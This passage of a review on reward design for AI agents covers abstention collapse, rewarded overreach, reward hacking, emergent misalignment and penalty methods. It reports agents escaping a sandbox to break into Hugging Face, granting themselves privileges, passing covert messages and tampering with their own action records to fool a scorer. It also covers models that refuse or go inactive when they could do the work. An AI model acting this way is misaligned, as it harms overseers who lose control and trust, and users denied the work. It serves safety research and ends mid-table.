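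To prevent this, the researchers made the reward for abstaining depend on the other attempts in the group. If at least one attempt is correct, abstentions and errors both score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score +1 and errors −1. In the first of two training stages, a random half of the questions use the +1/0 reward instead, under which a group of only errors and abstentions provides no training signal. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

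The first stage needs both rewards. With the +1/0 reward alone, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reward. The model answered 36.0% of the questions correctly with the group-dependent reward alone, compared with 42.7% with the mixture.

The table compares the results on Natural Questions. The last column gives the score per 100 questions when each error subtracts 1 point, which is the objective of the three-level reward.

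| Model and training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Llama, +1/0/−1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5, none | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5, +1/0/−1 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 |

KARL preserved more correct answers than the ordinary three-level reward in both models and did better on the paper's own measure of reliability, but it also left more wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, KARL scores higher for Llama and lower for Qwen2.5. With a penalty of 3, the three-level reward scores higher for both.

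One reason may be that KARL's reward lowers the answering threshold as well as avoiding the trap. Suppose seven other attempts at a question all give an answer, each with probability p of being right. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, so it beats answering only if (1 − p)⁷ is greater than p. This holds only when p is below about 20%, compared with a threshold of 50% under the ordinary reward. Some of KARL's extra answers, both right and wrong, may therefore come from a more lenient rule and not from better learning.

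### Why a correct rule can train a model to answer nothing

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this collapse can happen even when the penalty is right for the task. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 82%. A rational agent would answer the easy questions, earning an average of 0.45 on each, and abstain on the hard ones, where answering loses an average of 3.4.

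A model uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that makes it abstain more on hard questions can also make it abstain on easy ones. At the start of training, it answers nearly everything and loses about 1.5 per question. The large losses on the hard questions outweigh the small gains on the easy ones, so training pushes the model towards abstaining on both.

Once the model abstains on almost every question, it is hard to train it to answer again. If the model answers with probability P, the effect of the reward on that probability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.01 when P is 1%. The term meant to pull the model back towards its starting version contains the same factor, so it shrinks too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.5 towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees what looks like steady improvement.

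Che and colleagues prove that this collapse occurs only if answering everything loses reward on average, the questions share a limited set of parameters, and the model treats abstention as a separate action during training. In their simulation of easy and hard questions, a penalty of 4.5 led to complete abstention. A penalty of 1 did not, because answering everything then earned a small positive reward.

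Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the size of the penalty. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and the eighth gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a correct answer in its place would get +2.65. So when answers are this rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, it encourages the model to answer questions with success rates between 50% and 82%, even though the model should abstain on them under the rule. Discarding groups in which every attempt abstains doesn't prevent the collapse either. It makes each update stronger, but the model has to generate more attempts for each one.

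The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with factual questions, having the model use its first token to choose between answering and refusing. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 questions that it could answer well. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. Each version gave the same result in all three of its runs. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model refuse the easy ones.

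A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered, with an average answering probability of 65% at the end. A developer might stop training long before such a recovery.

### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model always answers and also reports its confidence c that the answer is right. After training, the developer applies the threshold L/(1 + L) to the reported confidence, and the system withholds answers that fall below it. The reward for each answer is:

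α × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1, because the Brier score is also high for answers that are predictably wrong. If c equals the true chance, the expected Brier score is 0.79 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and 0.91 for one with a 10% chance. Without the correctness term, the model could therefore increase its reward by making its answer worse. With α = 2, the expected totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the better answer earns more reward.

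On the same mixture of questions, this method raised the share of questions the 1.5B model would answer after training from 47% to 78–81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7B model, trained in a single run, answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a small linear readout of the model's internal state, not from its words, so the experiments don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well.

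### Penalty size and training method

After training with the +1/0/−1 reward, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 16% of questions, Llama on 54%, Granite on 78% and Qwen2.5-7B on 83%, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how often a trained model abstains. Only Qwen-3-4B began with more than half its answers right, so only it could earn a positive average reward by answering everything. This pattern fits the first condition for collapse in the theory of Che and colleagues. But weaker models should abstain more often anyway, so these rates don't prove that training went wrong. Better evidence that it did comes from the small-batch run, in which Llama abstained on every question, and from tests showing that models that had stopped answering still retained the answers.

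Models don't always learn to stop answering when answering every problem would lose reward. With a penalty of 10 on MATH, a model that was right 88.6% of the time would lose 0.25 per problem on average by answering them all, yet the trained model still answered about two thirds. Mohamadi and colleagues let their models reason before deciding whether to answer, while Che and colleagues made theirs decide with the first token. Reasoning first may help a model separate the problems it can solve from those it can't, though neither paper tests this directly.

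The two papers also differ on the best remedy. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher whenever errors were penalised than a model trained to state its confidence in words, with a threshold applied to that confidence. Che and colleagues got better results from confidence training, but they used short factual questions, read confidence from the model's internal state, and chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose reward. The results so far favour confidence training where most answers would initially be wrong, but don't show that it is better elsewhere.

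A small penalty can also reduce errors more efficiently than a large one. On MATH, a penalty of 1 removed more than half as many wrong answers as a penalty of 10, and it reduced correct answers by about one percentage point instead of about 26. For a model that is often wrong at first, starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves should be less likely to cause a collapse than starting with a large one, though none of these experiments tried it. At any penalty, a developer can't tell from the average reward whether the model has become careful or has just stopped answering. To find out, the developer has to measure how many questions the model answers and how many it gets right when it is required to answer.

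## What happens when overreach earns full reward?

When an agent succeeds by overreaching, an outcome reward strengthens that behavior as much as it would strengthen a permitted way of succeeding. In controlled experiments, agents trained this way learned to break limits stated in their instructions, even when they could have finished the task within those limits. OpenAI found that it had rewarded overreach while training the models behind a serious July 2026 break-in, but its account doesn't establish how much the reward contributed to the break-in.

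### Where overreach gets the strongest push

Suppose the invoice-repair agent makes eight attempts at each of three programs under the +1/0 schedule. For each program, one attempt uses the database password and succeeds.

| Program | Permitted repairs | Database successes | Failures and honest reports | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 1 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
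| Hard | 1 | 1 | 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| No permitted repair exists | 0 | 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

On the easy program, training strengthens each of the six permitted repairs as much as the overreach, so it mostly strengthens permitted work. On the last program, training strengthens only the use of the password. A task that can't be solved by permitted means therefore has no effect on the agent until one attempt succeeds by forbidden means, and from then on training on that task strengthens only those means.

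Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The term covers both overreach that produces a real success and behavior that only appears to succeed.

### Rewarded overreach in OpenAI's training

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test was an evaluation, which measures a model without training it, but OpenAI also reviewed the models' earlier training. Its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes two cases in which overreach earned reward.

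In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was only supposed to send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. As in the password example, stricter tests would not have helped, because the copy worked.

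In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, which the site's interface had no way to set. The agent gave itself privileges that nobody had granted it, changed the time and again earned a positive reward. Unlike this task, the first could be done within the rules, though with difficulty.

OpenAI then searched the models' written reasoning and actions from past training for similar behaviour. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Unauthorised probing of the surrounding computer systems also increased over part of one contributing run, and was especially common when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or broken.

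In the same training runs, some agents passed messages to one another through channels not meant for communication. In one run, the overall rate of such messages stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training had reinforced this behaviour too.

A developer can't solve the problem by discouraging every unexpected solution. OpenAI points out that users often want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable shortcuts and overreach during training.

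### Unsolvable tasks and persistent agents

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it runs too many to guarantee that the agent can solve each one as intended. In May 2026, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. Another needed a missing file from a protein database and left a note asking other agents to supply it. Notes like this grew into an improvised message board.

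OpenAI took that system offline in early July, after agents had compromised it. A new board appeared on 8 July. The agent that started it had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry into the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents used the board over the following days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

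The evaluation had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Some of the 198 may be solvable, since all we know is that every attempt so far had failed. But if an agent can't find the permitted solution, its chances are the same as if there were none.

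Persistence makes overreach more likely on such tasks. Suppose each search step has a 0.1% chance of uncovering a forbidden way to succeed. An agent then has about a 10% chance of finding one within 100 steps and a 63% chance within 1,000. If no permitted solution exists, the extra 900 steps can't produce an honest success, but under an outcome reward the agent gains nothing by stopping early with an honest report.

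OpenAI's data are consistent with this. Its models rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Yet persistence also lets an agent solve a hard task by permitted means, so OpenAI has good reason to train for it.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail any run whose answer plainly came from cheating, so many tried to make the cheating look legitimate, for example by tampering with records of their own actions.

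### Why the incident doesn't isolate the effect of reward

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of causes. The evaluation included apparently impossible tasks, the models persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The agents also exploited unknown vulnerabilities in the software around them, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities.

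When OpenAI later ran the evaluation with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Training had left the models able and sometimes inclined to overreach, but how often they did so depended heavily on the setting.

The rise during training could also have more than one cause. Rewarding overreach should make it more common, but an agent that gets better at using computers will also find more ways around a restriction. OpenAI reports no matching run in which overreach earned nothing, so its data can't separate the two effects. The account of training is OpenAI's own. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their inquiry did not cover checking its claims.

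### A controlled test of profitable overreach

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that the agent can always finish within its permissions but that earn it more reward if it exceeds them. In one, the agent completes a set of jobs using local computation and a limited number of requests to an external service. The instructions state the limit, but requests beyond it still go through and produce real work, and the reward depends only on the amount of work done.

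Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on this reward. A "profitable violation" in the table is a run that broke the limit and scored higher than any permitted strategy could. Each figure comes from 48 attempts.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% |
| Profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% |
| Finished without breaking the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% |
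| Work done under the limit's terms (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 |
| Work done when the agent had a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 |

The model reached the minimum goal in every attempt before and after training, so it never needed to overreach to finish. It overreached because extra work earned more reward. A developer could easily miss the change. As the last row shows, the trained model does more work when given a larger allowance, and a test that measures only the quality or quantity of work would record this as an improvement.

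In another version of the training, Shen subtracted a penalty for violations, and profitable violations disappeared on this task. The rise therefore came from what the training rewarded and not just from practice.

In a different task, the agent could earn reward by faking success. It had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, and the reward was based on that evidence. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the agent did less actual repair.

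Mixing in tasks that don't reward overreach slows the learning of overreach but may not prevent it. Shen compared training in which all tasks rewarded overreach with training in which only a quarter did. After a matched amount of training, the rate of profitable violations on the external-service task was 81.3% with the full set and 18.8% with the quarter mixture. But when training on the quarter mixture continued to 128 updates, the rate reached 97.9% on that task and 83.3% on a second task that also involved limited resources.

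Shen designed these tasks so that overreach would be rewarded, and used a single 4-billion-parameter model. The results show that an outcome reward can produce overreach against explicit instructions. How quickly this happens in a larger model, or in training where rewarded violations are rare and hard to find, remains open.

### How the behaviour starts, and why a stated rule may not stop it

Training can reinforce overreach only after the agent has tried it. Shen saw violations appear even on tasks where the untrained model's recorded attempts contained none. The behaviour can also come from earlier training on examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied models trained first on another model's solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The models learned to reward hack when as few as 1% of those solutions contained reward hacking. Reinforcement learning then made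 the hacking more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task.

Teaching the model a rule beforehand gives limited protection. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written principles, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained both this model and the original on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They tested both on new problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

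The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The model that had learned the principles also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward it for following them during the second training did not reduce the cheating. The earlier training had a more lasting effect on tasks unlike those in the second training. This model still cheated less than the original on short written exercises with an obvious way to game the grading.

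In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the original model and the models with principles for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models with principles to 60%. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal, but the models reasoned differently. The models with principles still considered their rules, but the reward had made them good at finding exceptions. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers.

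Similar reasoning has also appeared outside such experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cases where Anthropic's models reached the open internet during exercises. One model, Mythos 5, repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. The resemblance doesn't prove that a reward for overreach caused this, since a model may misjudge its situation for other reasons.

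### Does reward hacking spread to other misconduct?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might also become less trustworthy in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that used the company's own training tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the tasks went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals.

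The study also found a way to prevent most of this without changing the reward, called inoculation prompting. When the researchers told the model in its training prompts that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the behaviour did not spread to other misconduct.

Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described ways to cheat, and successful training runs ended with the model cheating almost every time. They then scored each model on ten measures of misconduct, eight from simulated conversations and two from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

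Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that had never learned to cheat. Other runs used prompts that gave permission, including one that stated that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models from those runs scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

The reward was the same in both conditions, so reward alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that cheating against the developer's wishes strengthens a link the model already has between cheating and other bad behaviour. With permission, the same action is a way of following instructions. In the repair example, an agent told that it may use the database no longer overreaches by doing so. Permission therefore limits the wider damage, but the agent still learns to use the database because doing so is rewarded. Permission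 can also make the model learn to cheat sooner.

The permission seems to work only when it is in the prompt. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to defend this view even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had received no permission. The model showed some of the misconduct before it started to cheat, but reinforcement learning increased it considerably.

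Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found that cheating spread less to other misconduct when they repeated the Anthropic experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the available cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. Their wider misconduct varied much more. One 32-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 27% of tests but averaged 6.4% across all misconduct measures. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, hardly changed.

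In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, giving models permission to cheat brought no measurable benefit. Models that the prompt openly asked to cheat had the highest average rate of misconduct, the opposite of the Anthropic result. But most of the rates were low and the margins of error were wide, so the experiments are weak evidence either way.

The findings also depend on the measure used. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini to hack rewards. Both became more likely to deceive users about their tools and to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. On current evidence, training that rewards cheating reliably produces more cheating on similar tasks and often produces some related misconduct. It causes a general change of character only in some models and training setups.

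### How common is overreach?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured overreach in finished models, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. The forbidden action was technically possible in every task, but the agent could always finish without it.

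The researchers ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of them. The rate for individual combinations of model, effort and framework ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

Agents exceeded their authority about as often when they completed the task as when they did not. They completed it in 6,327 runs and overreached in 1,209 of those, or 19.1%. If these had been training runs with an outcome reward, almost one in five rewarded runs would have reinforced overreach.

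More reasoning also made little difference to overreach, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. That difference may partly reflect which tasks and models led agents to consult the user, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area.

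The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. The tasks came from known incidents and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, which probably raises the rate. But the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance for each task, so they may have missed other kinds of overreach. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so they provide little evidence about the long, persistent work that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

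Anthropic searched far more material in its own records. The Next Web reports that the company scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review. That isn't a comparable rate, because a flag means only that a transcript needed a second look.

We can't tell from these figures why the agents overreached. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in one software framework and 18.9% in another, although its training was the same in both. An agent may also misread an ambiguous instruction or copy behaviour from its training examples. To measure how much reward contributes, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and reward overreach in only one of them, as Shen did on a small scale.

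## How can overreach be penalised without teaching inaction?

Overreach stops increasing an agent's average reward once the average penalty for it exceeds the reward from the extra success it brings. But if the penalty is too large, or often falls on permitted work by mistake, doing nothing can become the best choice. The range of penalties that avoids both problems depends mainly on how accurately the training process detects violations.

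### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the invoice-repair agent succeeds 50% of the time by permitted means and 90% of the time with the database password. Under the +1/0 schedule, using the password raises its expected reward by 0.4. A path penalty removes this advantage if:

penalty × chance of detection > 0.4

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
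| 20% | 2 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 1% | 40 |

According to Shen, if violations are always detected, the penalty must exceed the gap between the best reward the agent can get by breaking the rules and the best it can get within them. This gap varies between tasks. If no permitted repair exists, the agent's alternative is an honest report worth 0. The gap is then 0.9, and if violations are detected 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2).

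Cancelling the reward for detected overreach deters it less than a larger penalty would. Using the password still earns 0.9 whenever it succeeds undetected, so its expected reward drops below 0.5 only if the chance of detection exceeds 44%. A reward floor at zero weakens a larger penalty in the same way.

The condition also assumes that a larger penalty has a larger effect, which is not always true in standard GRPO. Suppose one of eight attempts uses the password and succeeds, while three of the other seven succeed and four fail. If the checker misses the overreach, that attempt's advantage is +1.00. If the checker catches it, the advantage can't fall below −2.65, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With 20% detection, the average advantage is at least +0.27 whatever the penalty, so training still strengthens the overreach. In this group, no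 penalty can discourage the overreach unless detection exceeds 27%. Methods that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this problem.

### Penalising the action itself

RLVP, the method that Li and Shi published in July 2026, attaches penalties to individual actions:

1. At each step, a rule engine checks the agent's action against the situation just before it. The engine is a fixed program, not a learned model.
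2. If the action breaks a rule, the method applies a penalty to the tokens of that action. If the action meets an obligation, such as a required check, its tokens receive a credit.
3. At the end, the whole attempt receives an outcome reward.
4. The method normalises the outcome rewards and the path scores separately, then combines them. This keeps the outcome reward from drowning out penalties that occur only rarely.

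Suppose the repair agent reads ten source files, opens the database without permission and then gets the invoices right. A single score for the attempt would apply equally to reading the files and opening the database. RLVP penalises only the command that opened the database. The outcome reward still reinforces that command along with the agent's other actions, so the penalty has to outweigh that reward.

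Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by running real commands in an isolated system. The penalties applied to destructive commands, such as dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B with five random seeds under each reward. The table gives averages, with standard deviations across seeds where the paper reports them.

| Measure | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
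|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Success rate | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by much more than the variation between seeds, and the agent did not become passive to achieve this. The success rates are less informative because both are very low and vary so much that a comparison with five seeds could miss a real drop in success. Li and Shi acknowledge that they have not yet confirmed the result on a highly capable model.

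This is also an easy test in one respect, because an agent that almost never completes the task rarely earns an outcome reward by breaking a rule, so there is seldom a reward to offset the penalty. The password case is harder because the agent gets the reward by overreaching.

Shen's experiment covers that case. On the task with a limited number of external requests, the agent broke the limit in 8.3% of attempts when any violation subtracted 1 from the reward, compared with 75.0% without the penalty. The penalised agent also stayed active. When it had a larger allowance, it used the extra requests in 93.8% of attempts and completed 0.965 of the possible work, more than before training. The checker in these tasks recorded every violation, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty works when detection is unreliable. The penalty reduced violations only partly when it was introduced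 after the model had learned to overreach.

### The inaction trap

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. It resembles the collapse into abstention, in which an agent stops answering.

False alarms make the trap more likely. Suppose that the checker penalises 20% of attempts that use the password, but also penalises some permitted attempts by mistake. Permitted work must then earn more on average than both overreach and doing nothing, which scores 0. With the success rates from above, the penalty has to stay within these limits:

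| Permitted attempts penalised by mistake | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | No limit |
| 5% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 5 |
| 15% | 8.0 | 3.3 |

At a false-alarm rate of 15%, no penalty satisfies both conditions. The upper limit on the penalty also falls when the agent is less capable. If permitted methods succeed only 5% of the time, as they might early in training, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, any penalty above 1 makes permitted work worse than doing nothing. Overreach still earns more than doing nothing until the penalty reaches 4.5, so no penalty makes permitted work the best choice.

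Li and Shi propose four design rules for a penalty that avoids the trap:

- **Penalise specific actions, not a lack of progress.** The easiest way to avoid a penalty for unproductive steps is to take no steps.
- **Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.** In a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, a penalty for faulty proof steps and no reward for success reduced success to almost zero in all three runs.
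- **Pair the penalty with a credit for the compliant action.** On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, removing this credit slowed learning and made it less stable. The credit isn't always enough: in the theorem-proving experiment, adding one to the penalty rescued only one run in three.
- **Make sure the agent can find the compliant action, and that it can't game the check.** In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. No method that relied on rewards alone ever learned this, because the agent never tried it. After a single demonstration, it succeeded on every test task.

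Across five seeds on the administration and customer-service tasks, only the full recipe reliably achieved high success with almost no violations. It included the penalty, the credit and a few demonstrations, and phased out the path scores once the agent complied. Phasing them out is riskier when overreach raises the outcome reward, because the remaining reward then encourages overreach again.

The last rule is also a reason not to let a language model decide what to penalise. Li and Shi replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgement of its actions. This critic caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were false. Agents trained with it averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Over three runs, agents trained with the rule engine averaged 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47. One fully successful run and two failures would give that success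 rate, so the comparison supports the rule engine more clearly on violations than on success.

Another approach is to penalise giving up. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that manages how long a model reasons. On its own, a penalty for exceeding the reasoning budget would encourage the controller to stop before it had solved the question, so the paper also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. In the repair example, however, a similar rule would penalise an agent that stops early because it has correctly found that no permitted repair exists.

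### Avoiding a tool altogether

Inaction can also be limited to particular tools. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on simulated banking, travel and office tasks where planted text tried to divert the agent. A program derived from a written policy checked every action. Training taught the model to prefer compliant successes over attempts at the same task that contained a forbidden action. On new tasks, attempts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, while overall task completion rose from 35.5% to 39.9%.

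The averages do not show that the agent had largely stopped using some tools, even where the policy allowed them. Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. In the travel tasks, the agent no longer created calendar events, and its success on tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to zero. The test included only two such user tasks, each combined with several attacks.

Yu attributes part of this to the training examples. None of the compliant attempts included a permitted payment, so the model could reduce its violations by never paying. For a model to learn the rule instead of avoiding the tool, its training examples have to include the same action in both permitted and forbidden contexts. But this isn't sufficient, because the compliant attempts did include 25 permitted calendar events.

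False alarms contributed to the problem too. Of 71 successful training attempts that the checker marked as violations, 26 contained a change the user had requested. Yu recommends first running the checker on the untrained model's attempts to see whether it rejects legitimate actions.

In a separate test on airline customer service, a model trained in a similar way changed no bookings in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, because some requests required no change. A developer who tracked only violations and success could miss this inaction, but counting how often the agent uses each tool with permission would reveal it.

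### A penalty that adjusts during training

A fixed penalty requires the developer to estimate both the gain from overreach and the chance of detecting it. A constrained Markov decision process instead sets a limit on violations and lets training find the penalty. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem in its standard form:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

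Here the cost could be the number of violations per attempt, and d is the limit. The usual solution gives the cost a price λ, so that the agent trains on:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × cost

This is the form in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026); a fixed path penalty is the same formula with λ frozen. After each round of training, the method updates the price, as *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes:

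new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + α × (measured cost − d)

The step size α controls how fast the penalty weight λ changes. Suppose the limit is 0.02 violations per attempt, λ is 1 and α is 5. λ rises to 1.4 if the agent averages 0.10 violations per attempt, and falls to 0.95 if it averages 0.01. The weight therefore keeps rising while violations exceed the limit, and falls when a lower weight might be enough. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to GRPO.

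This saves the developer from guessing the penalty, but it still depends on detecting violations. If the checker catches only 20% of violations, an agent right at a limit of 0.02 detected violations per attempt actually commits 0.10.

A limit on the average number of violations also allows several in one episode. In a simulated moral dilemma from *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), an agent trained with an adjusted penalty committed up to three violations in an episode. An agent limited to one violation per episode exceeded that limit in 0.4% of episodes and earned about the same average reward.

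The size of the penalty can also fail to stabilise. On a pendulum-control task in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the best saved version of the agent had a violation rate of about 8%, but the final version averaged 43% and varied very widely between runs. Blocking each unsafe action before it took effect kept violations at zero.

### Fixed and adjusted penalties for language-model agents

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) made the broadest direct comparison so far in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They compared eleven rewards for training agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The agents saw their remaining budget at every turn and could exceed it.

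Penalising overspending improved both compliance and success within budget, compared with rewarding success alone. Scoring every over-budget attempt −1 generally produced the best compliance. A reward called Dual combines an adjusted price with a penalty that grows with the overspend. On average, it came closest to the best success rate at each budget. It adjusts the price separately for each budget, so the agent can't make up for exceeding a tight budget by staying within a generous one.

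The fixed score may have led to better compliance because its penalty is larger. It puts a success over budget 2 points below a success within budget, whereas the two parts of Dual together subtract at most 1. Lamb and colleagues also measured spending exactly, so their results don't show which design works better when some violations are missed.

An adjusted penalty weight has a clearer advantage when an agent must meet several limits at once, because improving on one can violate another. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a separate weight for each limit. Its methods met every limit in all six combinations of task domain and model, while prompt searches that used fixed weights or ranked trade-offs each did so in at most one. However, *CAPO* used the adjusted weights to rewrite the agent's instructions and left its parameters unchanged. In the same study, agents whose parameters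 were trained with fixed penalties did not stay within the limits across domains.

### Penalties revised during training

All these methods need someone to specify the forbidden behaviour in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called Dynalize that writes new penalties during training.

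Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for undesirable patterns that training is about to reinforce and proposes at most one new penalty. A second model checks every response against the current list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The method drops a penalty when no response in a step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write clinical counselling replies and, separately, short stories. The main reward came from a model of human preferences. The table shows scores on outside tests of quality, averaged over the last part of training.

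| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
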